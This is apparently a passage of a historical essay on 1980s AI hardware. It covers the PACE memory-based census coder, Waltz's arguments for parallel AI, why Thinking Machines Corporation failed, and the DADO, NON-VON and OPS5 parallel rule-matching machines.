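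*Trading MIPS and Memory for Knowledge Engineering* (Creecy et al., 1992) compared AIOCS with a memory-based program called PACE, the Parallel Automated Coding Expert. (MIPS are millions of instructions per second, a measure of computer speed.) Robert Creecy worked at the Census Bureau, but co-authors Brij Masand and Waltz worked at Thinking Machines, which sold the hardware and so had a stake in the result.

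PACE worked from 132,247 answers to the 1980 census. Clerks had coded each one three times and experts had reviewed the codes, because the Bureau needed reliable data for testing AIOCS. PACE broke each answer into words and labelled each word with the question it came from. "Attorney" given as an occupation usually means a lawyer, but given as an industry it more often means a clerk or secretary in a lawyer's office.

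The researchers also tried pairs of words. General machinery accounted for 24% of the answers with "shop" in the industry field, 29% of those with "machinist" in the occupation field, and 93% of those with both. About 65,000 stored answers produced more than 4.5 million single words and pairs, and a CM-2 with 32,768 processors could calculate all their weights in under ten minutes.

Programs that search text often reduce words to a common stem, so that "attorney" and "attorneys" count as the same word. This did not help with the census data, where 98% of the uses of "attorneys" belonged to the legal services industry but only 68% of the uses of "attorney" did. Merging the two would have discarded useful information that nobody had thought to look for.

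Stanfill and Waltz's weights had a weakness here, because they didn't vary by category. The word "weaver" referred to cloth weavers 84% of the time and otherwise to basket, wire and metal weavers. Its weight of 0.71, mostly from 0.84², applied equally to every kind of weaver. PACE could instead use a different weight for each category, 0.84 for a stored cloth weaver and 0.07 or less for the others.

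For industry codes, the best way to combine the weights was

nearness = 1 − (1 − *w*₁)(1 − *w*₂)(1 − *w*₃)…,

where each *w* is the probability of the stored answer's category, given one of the shared features. Suppose one stored answer shares a single feature with a weight of 0.9, and another shares three features with weights of 0.4. Simple addition prefers the second, by 1.2 to 0.9. The formula prefers the first, by 0.9 to 0.78. But weak evidence can still add up, and five features with weights of 0.4 give 0.92, which beats a single feature with a weight of 0.5.

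For occupation codes, a simpler method did better. PACE added the weights of single words and took a weighted vote among the 12 nearest answers. In one real case, "apprentice painter" and "apprentice carpenter painter" tied for the highest score, and taking the latter would have given the wrong code, for carpenters' apprentices. But seven of the 15 nearest answers had the correct code, for construction painters, and no other code had as many.

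PACE referred an answer to the clerks when its confidence in the best category fell below that category's threshold. It calculated confidence as A/(A + B), where A was the score of the best category and B that of the runner-up. Scores of 90 and 10 gave a confidence of 0.9, and scores of 50 and 50 gave 0.5. Creecy and Masand illustrated the trade-off between accuracy and the number of answers accepted with ten answers that the program had put into one category. If it accepted only the six with the highest confidence, five were right (83%), but if it accepted all ten, six were right (60%).

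The researchers set the thresholds so that the program was at least as accurate as the clerks, who were right about 90% of the time on industries and 86% on occupations. They then measured how many answers each system could code at that standard.

| | PACE | AIOCS |
|---|---|---|
| Industry answers coded | 63% | 57% |
| Occupation answers coded | 57% | 37% |
| Both, on average | 60% | 47% |
| Labour to build the system | 4 person-months | 192 person-months |

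Waltz had reported slightly different figures for PACE a year earlier, 67% for industry and 53% for occupation, but the average was about the same. He calculated that PACE would have saved more than $2 million in clerical work compared with AIOCS, on a machine that cost about $1 million. PACE ran on a CM-2 with 8,192 processors and could code ten answers a second, fast enough to code the whole census in about 25 days. But the comparison used old data, and the Bureau used AIOCS for the 1990 census.

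### What the examples replaced

The labour figures are the most striking result, but they leave out the work of building the database of 132,247 examples. Waltz noted this omission for the 192 person-months, and it also applies to PACE's four. Hand coding cost about 68 cents an answer, so coding the whole database three times would have cost roughly $270,000, not counting the experts' review. If a month of skilled work cost $5,000, that would add 54 person-months and bring PACE's total to 58, about a third of 192 instead of a forty-eighth.

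Creecy and Masand replied that the Bureau had to build the database anyway to test AIOCS. This is a reasonable defence of the project's budget, but a test needs far fewer examples than PACE used. Their test sets had as few as 5,000 answers, while they said that halving the stored examples would have seriously hurt PACE.

The study supports a limited form of the substitution claim. PACE did well with almost no hand-written knowledge about jobs, but it depended on a large number of human judgments. These judgments were easier to collect than rules, because a clerk can assign an answer to a category without being able to state a rule for doing so. Creecy and Masand pointed out that experts can seldom identify the rules they use.

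Waltz explained the weakness of rules with Zipf's law, an observed pattern in which the second most common kind of case appears half as often as the first, the third a third as often, and so on. Suppose a task has 10,000 kinds of case that follow this pattern, and each rule covers one kind. The first 100 rules cover 53% of all cases. Another 100 raise this only to 60%, and reaching 90% takes nearly 3,800. The AIOCS experts similarly found that adding phrases and rules often barely improved the results and sometimes made them worse. A memory-based program, by contrast, needs only one stored example of a rare case to recognize the next one.

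Rare cases slow down the memory-based method too, because someone has to collect an example of each. In a simpler version of the industry task, accuracy rose by 12 percentage points as the researchers increased the stored examples from a tenth of the database to all of it, a gain of three or four points per doubling. They expected 264,000 examples to bring accuracy to as much as 75% if the program coded every answer. PACE did improve with more data, as the substitution claim requires, but if the trend continued, matching the clerks' 90% would take four or five more doublings, or several million examples that people had already coded.

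There are two other reasons for caution about the comparison. PACE learned from the words people had written, while AIOCS relied mainly on phrases from the manuals, which people may not use. Better phrases for AIOCS might have narrowed the gap. The researchers also tested PACE on answers from the same census as its stored examples. The 1990 answers would have included ten years of new companies and job titles, and the researchers did not measure how much accuracy PACE would have lost.

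It is also unclear how much of the result needed a parallel machine. Creecy had earlier used the same examples to build a statistical classifier on a serial computer, which was too limited to let it use pairs of words. It did worse than AIOCS, which seems to support the speed claim. But PACE's biggest advantage over AIOCS was on occupations, 20 points against six on industries, and the best method for occupations used only single words. An ordinary computer can match single words with an inverted index, by reading the lists for the dozen or so words in a new answer. Creecy and Masand noted that serial computers usually handled similar searches this way.

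The researchers' stronger argument was that a fast machine let them try many variations and test each one thoroughly. At ten answers a second, a test on 5,000 answers takes about eight minutes. On a machine a hundred times slower it takes about 14 hours, so someone choosing among weights, formulas and numbers of neighbours would get one or two results a day. The claim that speed mattered holds up well here, though Hillis's reason in 1981 was that he wanted a program that answered quickly. The Census researchers gained most from being able to compare versions of their program quickly.

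### Neural networks and evolved programs

Neural networks also learned from examples but did not store them. A neural network consists of many simple units, loosely modelled on neurons, and each connection between units has a strength, or weight. During training, the program presents an input, compares the network's output with the right answer, and adjusts the weights to reduce the error. NETtalk, the best-known example of the 1980s, started with random weights and trained on the pronunciations of about 4,500 words. It could then pronounce new words fairly accurately.

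Waltz (1987), in *Connectionist Models*, wrote that such networks are attractive because they find the nearest match instead of requiring an exact one, learn, tolerate faults, and might scale up by many orders of magnitude. They also fit the architecture claim better than the census program did, because every unit or connection could have its own processor. The usual training method, back-propagation, passes errors backwards through the network to calculate how much to change each weight. Guy Blelloch and Charles Rosenberg, one of NETtalk's creators, worked on training networks on the Connection Machine in 1987. The Chessprogramming wiki lists papers on back-propagation by Waltz, Xiru Zhang and others from 1989 and 1990.

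By a rough estimate, a CM-2 would need at least a minute to train a neural network with 20,000 connections on 50,000 examples, while a serial computer doing a million operations a second would need about five and a half hours. The CM-2 estimate gives each connection its own processor. Each example requires one message forward and one back along every connection, which takes 1.2 milliseconds at 600 microseconds per round of messages, plus time for the arithmetic. That allows at most 17 million weight updates a second. The serial estimate assumes 20 operations per connection for each example. The simple CM-2 layout spends most of its time on messages, so a programmer could do better by arranging the connections in a regular pattern and avoiding the general communication network.

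Hillis (1988), in *Intelligence as an Emergent Behavior*, also described using simulated evolution to produce programs that sort numbers, instead of writing them by hand. Each program was a fixed pattern of comparisons and exchanges. For example, a program can sort three numbers by comparing the first and second, then the second and third, then the first and second again, swapping any pair that is in the wrong order. This turns 3, 1, 2 into 1, 3, 2 and then into 1, 2, 3, and the last comparison changes nothing.

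Hillis started with a population of several hundred thousand such programs. Those that sorted more accurately and efficiently were more likely to survive, and the survivors produced offspring by combining their patterns, with occasional random changes. Hillis reported that after tens of thousands of generations the population contained very efficient sorting programs, though he did not understand in detail how they worked. He did not compare them with the best human-designed programs.

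Hillis took the experiment as evidence that people might create intelligence without fully understanding it. He drew the same lesson from simulations of fluids. A computer can reproduce whirlpools with billions of simplified particles that obey a few rules, without anyone solving the equations of fluid flow. But he admitted that the physicists who built those simulations used their extensive knowledge of fluids to decide which features mattered. His sorting experiment had a similar advantage, since a computer can easily check whether a list is in order, but nobody had an equally simple test for common sense.

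### Waltz's case for a different kind of AI

Waltz thought these programs were early examples of a different approach to AI. He argued in 1988 that the computers available to researchers had shaped their ideas about thinking. A serial computer is good at trying one possibility after another, so for thirty years researchers had treated intelligence as a search guided by rules of thumb. Psychologists had encouraged this view by asking people to describe their thoughts while solving problems and concluding that people mostly worked by trial and error.

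Waltz doubted that this approach could lead to common sense, partly because rules always have more exceptions. Birds can fly unless they are penguins or ostriches, or are dead, or have pinioned wings or feet stuck in cement, and nobody can list every exception. Waltz and Stanfill suggested that people solve problems mostly by recalling similar situations, and search much less than AI researchers had assumed. On this view, logical reasoning develops from experience. A child who remembers a cut, a pinch and a burn gradually forms a general idea of pain, and later of cause and effect.

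Waltz also made a practical argument for parallel machines. A truly intelligent system would be larger than any program people had ever written, and adding programmers to a project does not speed it up much, so much of the system would have to learn its own structure. Looking up memories and training networks both take a great deal of computing, and parallel machines were the cheapest way to buy it. Doubling the speed of a serial computer usually more than doubled its price, while a parallel machine could share its disks, power supplies and control circuits among more processors. Waltz estimated that a given amount of computing cost about a twentieth as much on the Connection Machine as on a serial supercomputer.

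He did not expect memory-based programs to be enough on their own. In the near term he wanted to combine them with traditional AI, using memory to find a tentative answer and rules to check whether the differences between the old case and the new one mattered. In the longer term he favoured Marvin Minsky's "society of mind", in which a mind consists of a great many simple agents, each responsible for very little. He also thought no system could learn everything from a random starting point. Two-month-old babies already show surprise when one object seems to pass through another, so an intelligent machine would probably need some of its structure built in.

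Waltz estimated when hardware equal to the brain might cost $20 million, the price of the most expensive supercomputer at the time. He took his figures for the brain from the mathematician Jack Schwartz.

| | One Connection Machine | Human brain | Affordable by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing speed, in bits per second | 3.6 × 10¹² | about 7 × 10¹⁹ | 2012 |
| Memory, in bytes | 2 × 10⁹ | 4 × 10¹⁶ | 2017 |

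A Connection Machine cost about $4 million, so $20 million would buy five, which together would be four million times too slow to match the brain. Waltz assumed that computers would become a thousand times faster every ten years, the US military's goal for its Strategic Computing programme. At that rate, $20 million would buy enough speed in about 22 years, and he allowed 25. Enough memory to match the brain would have cost about $20 trillion at 1988 prices. Memory prices had been falling tenfold every five years, so the cost would take 30 years to reach $20 million.

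These dates depend heavily on the estimate of the brain's computing speed. In his thesis, Hillis had put it at 10¹³ switching events a second. If one event is roughly one bit of calculation, a single Connection Machine was already a third as fast as the brain, but on Schwartz's estimate it was twenty million times slower. If machines improve a thousandfold every ten years, the difference between the two estimates moves the dates by about 23 years.

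Waltz expected the hardware to be the easiest part. He thought researchers would probably need until well after 2017 to work out how the mind is organized, build the software and senses, and supply the knowledge. Even a machine with the right structure might need twenty years to learn what an adult knows, and he expected that researchers would have to repeat the experiment.

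## Why Thinking Machines Corporation failed

Waltz's timetable assumed that companies would keep building faster parallel machines, which required customers. Thinking Machines was the best test of whether AI could provide them. The company designed a computer for AI researchers but sold it mainly for other purposes. It led the market in parallel supercomputers by 1990 and filed for bankruptcy in August 1994. Taubes (1995) put most of the blame on its managers in *The Rise and Fall of Thinking Machines*, an article for the business magazine *Inc.*

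### The first customers

Hillis founded the company in May 1983 with Marvin Minsky and Sheryl Handler, who had helped to start a biotechnology firm. They had no business plan, but raised $16 million from William Paley, the founder of CBS, and other investors. The managers disagreed at once about who would buy the computer. A research director whom Minsky had recruited wanted a machine for many kinds of work, because it would have more buyers. Hillis and Handler wanted to sell AI researchers the machine described in Hillis's thesis, and they won after a year of argument.

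Funding from the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) made that choice affordable. DARPA wanted computers that could help weapons recognize targets and understand spoken orders, and in 1984 it offered Thinking Machines a contract worth about $4.5 million. Gilliam wrote in a history of DARPA's parallel computers that the company finished both the prototype and the full CM-1 ahead of schedule.

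Thinking Machines had trouble selling the CM-1, which cost about $5 million, because few AI laboratories could afford it. Other scientists had little use for it, because it could not run Fortran, the language of most scientific programs, and had no floating-point hardware. Gordon Bell, an architect of Digital's VAX computers, called it "a dog" for general scientific work. Taubes counted seven CM-1s sold, most with DARPA's help. Gilliam put the number at about twelve by 1987, with DARPA buying roughly half for its contractors.

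The CM-2 had Fortran and floating-point chips, which the CM-1 lacked, and scientists began to buy it. The chips were the part of the machine that owed least to Hillis's thesis, but Waltz told Taubes that many of the first customers did most of their computing on them and ignored the 64,000 one-bit processors.

GAO's *High Performance Computing* (1993), a report by Congress's auditors, gives a partial list of buyers. DARPA had helped to place 24 Connection Machines, at sites including the Naval Research Laboratory, NASA, Lockheed, Sandia National Laboratories and the National Center for Atmospheric Research. Physicists used a CM-2 to study the hot gas in fusion experiments. None of the listed machines was delivered at full size. The largest had about 16,000 processors when new, a quarter of the full design, and many had 8,000. By the estimates in Hillis's thesis, a quarter-sized CM-2 could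 hold about 3.6 million cells, slightly too few for the common-sense network he had invented the machine to run, so most of these customers could not have run it.

A few businesses bought machines too. Dow Jones used one for DowQuest, a service that took questions in English and found articles that answered them. American Express bought two and used them to search its credit-card records for patterns in customers' spending. Both uses resembled the text searching and memory-based reasoning of Waltz's group, so AI research did produce something companies would pay for. Garfinkel (1990), in *'Electronic Brain' Worthy of Name*, quoted an analyst saying Thinking Machines needed more sales like the one to Dow Jones.

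Garfinkel reported that customers had more than 50 machines by February 1990. The lowest later estimate of the total is 70, but the trade publication Tech Monitor reported that the company was still supporting 112 when it went bankrupt.

### Who paid

The company's sales and profits, as Taubes and Tech Monitor reported them, were:

| Year | Sales | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1989 | $45 million | profit of $0.7 million |
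| 1990 | $65 million | profit of $1 million |
| 1991 | $90 million | no profit |
| 1992 | – | loss of $17 million |
| 1993 | $82 million | loss of $20 million |
| 1994 | $40 million | loss of $54 million |

Thinking Machines made $1.7 million in its two profitable years and lost $91 million from 1992 to 1994.

In August 1991 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that DARPA had subsidized the sale of about 24 Connection Machines, sometimes paying the whole price. Taubes put the subsidies at $55 million, a fifth of what the company had earned until then. Rival makers complained, and the government stopped favouring the company.

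A fifth understates the company's dependence on public money, because it leaves out machines that other agencies paid for themselves. NASA, for example, spent $4.6 million on one in January 1993. GAO found that DARPA often helped by making purchases faster and cheaper. An ordinary government purchase could take two or three years, by which time the computer would be out of date, while DARPA had contracts that let it buy early copies quickly and at a discount.

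Bell argued in an interview that there was no natural market for the machines. In *Gordon Bell Makes His Case* (McCormack 1993), he estimated that investors, DARPA and government buyers had put $350 million to $500 million into Thinking Machines, and he called the result a massive failure. Hillis replied that government research contracts had averaged only $2.3 million a year and that almost all the rest came from sales, many of them to customers who already owned one machine and wanted another. But Hillis counted sales to government laboratories as commercial, so his figures do not show whether anyone would have bought the machines without public money. Bell was not neutral either, since he was a consultant for Kendall Square Research, a competitor.

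Taubes rejected the common explanation that cuts in defence spending after the Cold War caused the company's collapse, and the budget figures mostly support him. DARPA had $275 million for high-performance computing in the 1993 fiscal year, as part of an $800 million federal programme for large scientific problems such as climate modelling. Thinking Machines lost its privileged position in that programme, but the programme still had money. The company's sales were still $82 million in 1993, two years after the subsidies became a scandal.

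### The CM-5

DARPA wanted a machine that could do a trillion floating-point operations a second (a teraflop), and in November 1989 it gave Thinking Machines a $12 million contract to work towards one. Intel won a similar contract and planned to connect ordinary microprocessors, the general-purpose chips mass-produced for workstations and personal computers. Hillis told Garfinkel that he doubted this would work in the long run. A program for 100 processors is different from a program for 10,000, he said, so customers who started with a few processors would have to rewrite their software as the machines grew. Customers who started with a very large number could keep the same programs as the processors got faster.

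In October 1991 Thinking Machines announced the CM-5, which used ordinary microprocessors. *The Network Architecture of the Connection Machine CM-5* (1992), a paper by its designers, describes a machine with between 32 and 16,384 processors, each a SPARC chip, the type Sun Microsystems used in its workstations. Each chip had 32 megabytes of memory and a vector unit, a circuit that processes long lists of numbers. The vector unit could do 128 million floating-point operations a second, so the largest possible CM-5 would have reached two teraflops. Three separate networks replaced the hypercube.

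One CM-5 processor had as much memory as all 65,536 processors of a CM-1. This removed one of Hillis's main reasons for choosing SIMD in 1985, that a tiny processor had no room for its own program. The CM-5 was a MIMD machine, but programmers usually gave every processor a copy of the same program and made the processors wait for one another at the end of each parallel step. Processors with different kinds of data could follow different branches of that program at the same time, without the idle waiting this caused on the CM-1. Programmers could still write data-parallel programs, but these no longer needed special processors.

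Bell thought the company had little choice but to move away from its older SIMD design. In his 1992 article *Ultracomputers*, he wrote that large SIMD machines suited only a few very large problems, could barely run several users' jobs at once, and were uneconomical for a laboratory's ordinary mix of work. Some users viewed the older design more favorably. *An Assessment of the Connection Machine* (1990) praised data parallelism as much easier to think about than MIMD programming, but found serious weaknesses in the CM-2 itself.

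Each node of the CM-5 was the kind of computer Hillis had complained about in 1981, with one busy processor beside a large, idle memory. Thinking Machines had given up the architecture claim, at least as a guide to building hardware. It dropped the one-bit processor because scientists did not need it. This did not refute the claim, because hardly anyone had used the earlier machines for semantic networks and nobody had shown that the one-bit processor was bad at retrieving knowledge.

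In 1993 a CM-5 with 1,024 processors headed the TOP500, a ranking of the world's fastest computers, and even Bell congratulated users who reached about half of the machine's peak speed. But Taubes reported that the company had argued for 18 months before choosing the design, and that the CM-5 was slower than the CM-2 when it was announced. The planned chips were not ready, so some customers received slower ones. Buyers also could not easily find out how well the machine performed. A NASA official told GAO's auditors that he had heard the CM-5's performance called everything from "terrific" to "atrocious", with no measurements to support either view.

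### Why ordinary chips were so hard to beat

According to a National Academies report on the federal computing programme, designing a new microprocessor cost hundreds of millions of dollars, but manufacturers sold so many that each chip could cost a few hundred dollars. Thinking Machines took in $200 million from 1989 to 1991, so it could not have paid for even one such design. By the mid-1990s a single microprocessor could do 300 million floating-point operations a second, about a third of the speed of one processor in a Cray C-90, one of the fastest supercomputers.

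Bell compared the peak speed per dollar of computers in 1992. A traditional supercomputer gave 500 to 1,000 operations a second per dollar, the CM-5 gave 4,300, and a leading workstation gave about 5,000. The prices GAO collected suggest that Bell's figure for the CM-5 was, if anything, too high. Three CM-5s bought through DARPA in late 1992 and early 1993 cost between $31,000 and $39,000 per processor, or 3,300 to 4,100 operations a second per dollar. For the same peak speed, the CM-5 was therefore much cheaper than a traditional supercomputer such as a Cray, but more expensive than workstations. The extra money bought a fast network between the processors, which many problems did not need.

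Peak speed overstates the performance of parallel machines, because few programs reach it. Bell pointed out that a machine with 1,000 processors runs at half its peak speed only if 99.9% of the program runs in parallel, a consequence of Amdahl's law. A faster chip speeds up the whole program, including the serial part.

Massively parallel computers had to compete with faster conventional chips that ran the buyer's old software. Bell called fast serial processing "the enemy of parallelism." GAO found that programmers of massively parallel machines usually had to know how the memory was arranged, specify how the processors exchanged data, and search for errors without adequate tools. For most potential users, the cost of writing the software outweighed the gain in speed. They could instead keep their existing programs and buy a new workstation in a year or two.

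Delays quickly eroded a parallel computer's advantage over workstations. Bell expected buyers in 1995 to get 25,000 operations a second per dollar, five times what a workstation gave them in 1992, which is an improvement of about 70% a year. At that rate, a parallel computer with ten times a workstation's performance per dollar would lose its whole lead in a little over four years if its maker did not improve it. The 18 months that Thinking Machines spent arguing about the CM-5 would alone have cut its lead by more than half. Companies that used custom processors were hurt most because they had to pay for every improvement. The CM-5 could use newer SPARC chips as they appeared, and the company later offered a version with faster SuperSPARC processors.

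### The bankruptcy

By 1993 the directors had lost confidence in Handler, who was still chief executive. Richard Fishman, a lawyer and friend of Handler's who had joined as president, found that no outsider would invest while she was in charge, and arranged for her removal. He then spent months looking for a partner. IBM offered to take a minority stake if Thinking Machines switched to IBM's PowerPC chips and licensed some of its software to IBM for free, but the company refused. Sun was also interested, but neither IBM nor Sun wanted to take on the debts, which included about $36 million in future rent.

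In mid-August 1994, Thinking Machines filed for Chapter 11 protection, which shields a company from its creditors while it reorganizes. It immediately laid off about 140 of its 425 employees and had about 200 left when it filed a reorganization plan. Sun hired some of the hardware developers, and Hillis left and became an adjunct professor at MIT. Before leaving, he told the *New York Times* that he still wanted to make a thinking machine.

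The company stopped making its own parallel computers and turned to software. In Thinking Machines (1995), a press release about its recovery plan, the new chief executive admitted that the company could not keep growing by making very fast machines alone. Its new product, GlobalWorks, made a group of Sun servers joined by a fast network behave like one parallel machine. Bell had predicted in 1993 that ordinary computers connected by ordinary switches would eliminate specialized machines, and within three years Thinking Machines was selling software for such systems. Sun bought the parallel software business in 1996. Oracle bought what remained in 1999, chiefly for Darwin, a data-mining program that American Express had used.

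### Weak demand, cheap chips and bad management

Weak demand from AI researchers is well documented, but it explains the company's change of direction better than its bankruptcy. The CM-1 was built for AI researchers and sold about a dozen, many of them to DARPA. The research director who lost the argument in 1983 thought that designing for AI had set the company back three years in the real market. By 1991, though, Thinking Machines was selling mostly to scientists, and its sales were the highest in its history. Weak demand also has to be considered together with price. The Census Bureau's experiment suggested that some AI programs could save more than the hardware cost, but an AI laboratory with no clerks to replace could not recover the price that way.

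The best evidence for the effect of cheap chips is that companies with different managers and no interest in AI got into trouble at about the same time. Supercomputer Systems, which Steve Chen founded after designing machines for Cray Research, spent perhaps $250 million of IBM's money and never sold a computer. Cray Computer, Seymour Cray's second company, spent more than $200 million on a machine with very fast custom processors and went bankrupt in March 1995. The Los Angeles Times (1995) blamed the machine's extraordinary price, cheap alternatives and the Pentagon's loss of interest in experimental supercomputers. Kendall Square Research, the company Bell had favoured, also went bankrupt, though accounting irregularities contributed a lot to its failure. Sales at Convex, which made smaller supercomputers, fell from $232 million in 1992 to $144 million in 1994, and Hewlett-Packard bought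 the company the next year.

The survivors had other sources of income. Intel had its chip business, and in 1995 it sold the government a machine with 9,000 processors for $46 million. Cray Research moved into database servers for businesses. In 1990 Bell had bet Hillis that at the end of 1995 machines with fewer than 100 processors would still be doing more scientific computing than those with more than 1,000. According to Schatz (1996) in the magazine *Upside*, the market for very large machines had shrunk so much by then that Hillis thought they had both lost.

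The case for bad management rests on Taubes, some of whose main witnesses had lost arguments inside the company or helped to remove Handler. After the first profitable year, Handler signed a ten-year lease at $37 a square foot, while the software company Lotus, almost across the street, paid $8. At Lotus's rate the rent would have been about $1.3 million a year instead of $6 million. That is a large waste, but it accounts for less than a quarter of the $20 million lost in 1993. Between 1990 and 1993 yearly sales rose by $17 million and costs by about $38 million. The accounts do not show how much of the increase in costs came from extravagance and how much from developing and selling a machine while rivals' machines kept getting cheaper.

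Other decisions are harder to excuse. Analysts expected business customers to provide most of the growth, and the company already had American Express as a customer, yet it kept debating whether to form a business group because Hillis and Handler did not want to serve shops and banks. Jacek Myczkowski, a vice president who stayed on after the bankruptcy, told *SunExpert* magazine that the company had regarded selling as almost vulgar and had alienated potential customers. In 1990, several large computer companies wanted to merge or work with Thinking Machines, and Handler turned them all down. A merger then would probably have kept the company alive for some years, though it would not have saved the one-bit machine, which Thinking Machines was about to abandon anyway.

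## Machines built for rules and networks: DADO, NON-VON, SNAP and IXM2

The Connection Machine found customers by becoming a general-purpose computer. Other researchers kept to AI and designed their machines around one kind of program. Production systems looked like the best candidate because they spent most of their time on matching, which means checking which rules apply, and each check seemed independent of the others. A machine with a processor for every rule could do all the checks at once.

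### DADO's tree of processors

Stolfo and Shaw (1982), in *DADO*, described a machine of this kind that they were starting to build at Columbia University. It would have about 100,000 processors, each with some 2,000 bytes of memory, connected as a binary tree, with one processor at the top, two below it, four below those, and so on.

Each processor in DADO's tree could either carry out instructions broadcast from above, as in a SIMD machine, or disconnect its branch from the rest of the tree, run its own program and broadcast instructions to the processors below it. DADO could therefore act as thousands of small SIMD machines, each running a different program.

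To run a production system, DADO stores one rule in each processor at a chosen level of the tree. The processors below a rule hold the facts that might satisfy it, and the processors above the rules choose which rule to apply. In Stolfo and Shaw's example rule, a customer depends on a part if the part is an electronic component, a product contains the part, the company supplies that product to the customer, and the customer does not make the part.

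1. **Match.** Each rule's processor broadcasts the first word of a condition, here "Part-category", to the processors below it. Each of those compares the word with the fact it holds, and drops out if they differ. The rule's processor then broadcasts "electronic-component", and the processors that remain hold the matching facts. This takes as long for ten facts as for a thousand.
2. **Select.** Every processor with a satisfied rule sends a priority number to the processor above it, which passes on the larger of the two numbers it receives. With 2,000 rules, the winner's number reaches the top in about eleven steps.
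3. **Act.** The winning processor sends its changes to the top of the tree, which broadcasts them to all the rule processors. Each works out whether a change bears on its own rule, and if so updates the facts below it.

Matching gets harder when conditions share a variable. If one condition requires that a product contain a part and another requires that the part be an electronic component, both must refer to the same part. The machine must then join two lists of facts, which simple markers cannot do. Stolfo and Shaw proposed doing this with a method from Shaw's doctoral work on databases.

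The Columbia group built DADO2 with 1,023 processors, about a hundredth of the number in its 1982 design. Lerner, Maguire and Stolfo (1984), in *An Overview of the DADO Parallel Computer*, reported that a 15-processor prototype, DADO1, had been running since April 1983 and that DADO2 was nearly complete. Each DADO2 processor was an ordinary 8-bit Intel chip with 16,000 bytes of memory, eight times the original figure. Stolfo (1987), in *Initial performance of the DADO2 prototype*, described DADO2 as working.

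### NON-VON

Shaw's own machine was NON-VON, whose name was a dig at the von Neumann architecture. Its processors were also connected as a tree, but Shaw meant it for many kinds of symbolic work, including databases, and most of its processors were much simpler than DADO's. Each had 64 bytes of main memory, too little for a program of its own, so it carried out instructions broadcast from higher in the tree. A smaller number of larger processors near the top stored programs and broadcast the instructions, so different branches could run different programs. A full machine might have a million small processors and a thousand large ones.

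Hillyer and Shaw (1984), in *Execution of OPS5 Production Systems on a Massively Parallel Machine*, reported a working prototype with 63 small processors and another under construction with 8,191. Both took their instructions from a single VAX, so neither could be used to measure the benefit of independent branches. To estimate how fast a larger machine would run rules, they wrote a version of the Rete algorithm for 16,384 small processors and 32 large ones and tested it on a simulator. They predicted more than 850 rule applications a second, on hardware that would cost about as much as a VAX-11/780. The usual Lisp program for running rules applied between one and five a second on that VAX.

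The gain in that comparison is at least 170-fold, but not all of it comes from parallelism. Hillyer and Shaw assumed large processors that ran three million instructions a second, several times the speed of a VAX. They also compared compact machine-level code with Lisp. A faster serial program, written in the language Bliss, already applied 5 to 12 rules a second on the same VAX.

Shaw left Columbia in 1986 for the investment bank Morgan Stanley, and later founded the hedge fund D. E. Shaw.

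### What real rule programs do

At Carnegie Mellon University, Anoop Gupta, Charles Forgy (the inventor of Rete) and Allen Newell (one of the founders of AI) studied how much parallelism rule programs contain. They measured six existing programs averaging 910 rules each, all written in OPS5, the language of R1. R1 had grown to about 2,000 rules, but a typical cycle affected only about 30 of them (35 or 50 by other counts). For example, when R1 assigns a disk drive to a controller, its rules about cabinets and power supplies do not need to be checked again.

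The 30 affected rules also need very different amounts of work. Suppose that matching takes 72 milliseconds in a cycle on one processor. Of the 30 rules, 24 need 1 millisecond each, five need 6 and one needs 18. If each of the program's 2,000 rules has its own processor, 1,970 processors have nothing to do in that cycle, and 24 of the others finish after 1 millisecond. The processors must all wait for the slowest rule, because the program cannot choose what to do next until it knows every rule that applies. Matching therefore takes 18 milliseconds, a speed-up of four, and the 2,000 processors are busy for 0.2% of the available time. If choosing and applying the rule takes another 8 milliseconds, which extra processors cannot shorten, the whole cycle falls from 80 milliseconds to 26, a speed-up of about three.

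To match rules faster, the machine would have to divide the work on the slow rule. If the program could split the 18-millisecond job into three 6-millisecond pieces that run side by side, matching would take 6 milliseconds and the speed-up would rise to 12. But 12 processors could do that if they shared out the small jobs so that none was idle, and the other 1,988 would add no speed.

In *Parallel Algorithms and Architectures for Rule-Based Systems*, Gupta, Forgy and colleagues (1986) estimated that parallelism would in practice speed up rule-based programs less than tenfold. Parallelism gained so little because each change to the facts affects few rules, those rules need widely different amounts of processing, and a program makes only a few changes before choosing the next rule. They recommended 32 to 64 fast processors sharing one memory, with the matching of rules to facts divided into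 very small tasks.

Gupta's summary of a talk at Stanford, circulated by Gerlach (1986) in *Seminar*, put the speed-up at around tenfold, where people had at first expected 100-fold to 1,000-fold. Tenfold is a fair figure for a typical program, but the same summary reported simulated speeds ranging from 5 to 27 times that of the best serial program on the same kind of processor.

The projected speeds of the competing machines look odd next to their processor counts.

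| Hardware | Processors | Rules applied per second |
|---|---|---|
| VAX-11/780, Lisp | 1 | 1–5, measured |
| VAX-11/780, compiled language OPS83 | 1 | 30–50, projected |
| DADO2 | 1,023 | 85, projected |
| NON-VON | 16,384 small and 32 large | 850, simulated |
| Shared-memory machine | 32–64 | 3,800, simulated |

These figures are not directly comparable, because the programs differed and DADO2's 8-bit chips were far slower than the processors assumed in the last two rows. Stolfo estimated that modern 32-bit chips would make DADO2 sixteen times faster, bringing it to about 1,360 rules a second. That is still well under half of what Gupta's group expected from a machine with a sixteenth as many processors.

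### Measurements on a real machine

Simulations can leave out delays that occur on real machines, such as the time processors spend waiting for one another. Gupta, Tambe and colleagues (1988), in *Parallel Implementation of OPS5 on the Encore Multiprocessor*, ran three rule programs on a commercial computer with 16 processors and shared memory. Weaver planned chip wiring, Rubik solved Rubik's cube and Tourney drew up tournament schedules. Before running anything in parallel, they rewrote the OPS5 software in efficient compiled code and measured how much faster that alone made it than the Lisp version.

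| Program | Rules | Gain from better code on one processor | Further gain from 13 parallel processes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weaver | 637 | 12.9 times | 8.2 times |
| Rubik | 70 | 12.1 times | 11.4 times |
| Tourney | 17 | 24.6 times | 2.4 times |

In all three cases, better software on one processor sped up the program more than the 13 parallel processes did. The largest parallel speedup in any of their tests was 12.4-fold. Gupta and his co-authors complained that other researchers often unfairly compared a highly tuned parallel program with the slow Lisp one. For Weaver, the software and parallel speedups multiply to roughly a hundredfold, so a research group could truthfully report that figure even though parallel hardware had made the program only eight times faster.

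In *A Multiprocessor Architecture for Production System Matching*, Kelly and Seviora (1987) predicted from simulations that several hundred processors could match rules at least a hundred times faster than "current implementations". If that meant the Lisp version, good compiled code on a single processor might have achieved most of the gain. If it meant good compiled code, they had found far more parallelism than Gupta's group, by breaking Rete into individual comparisons.

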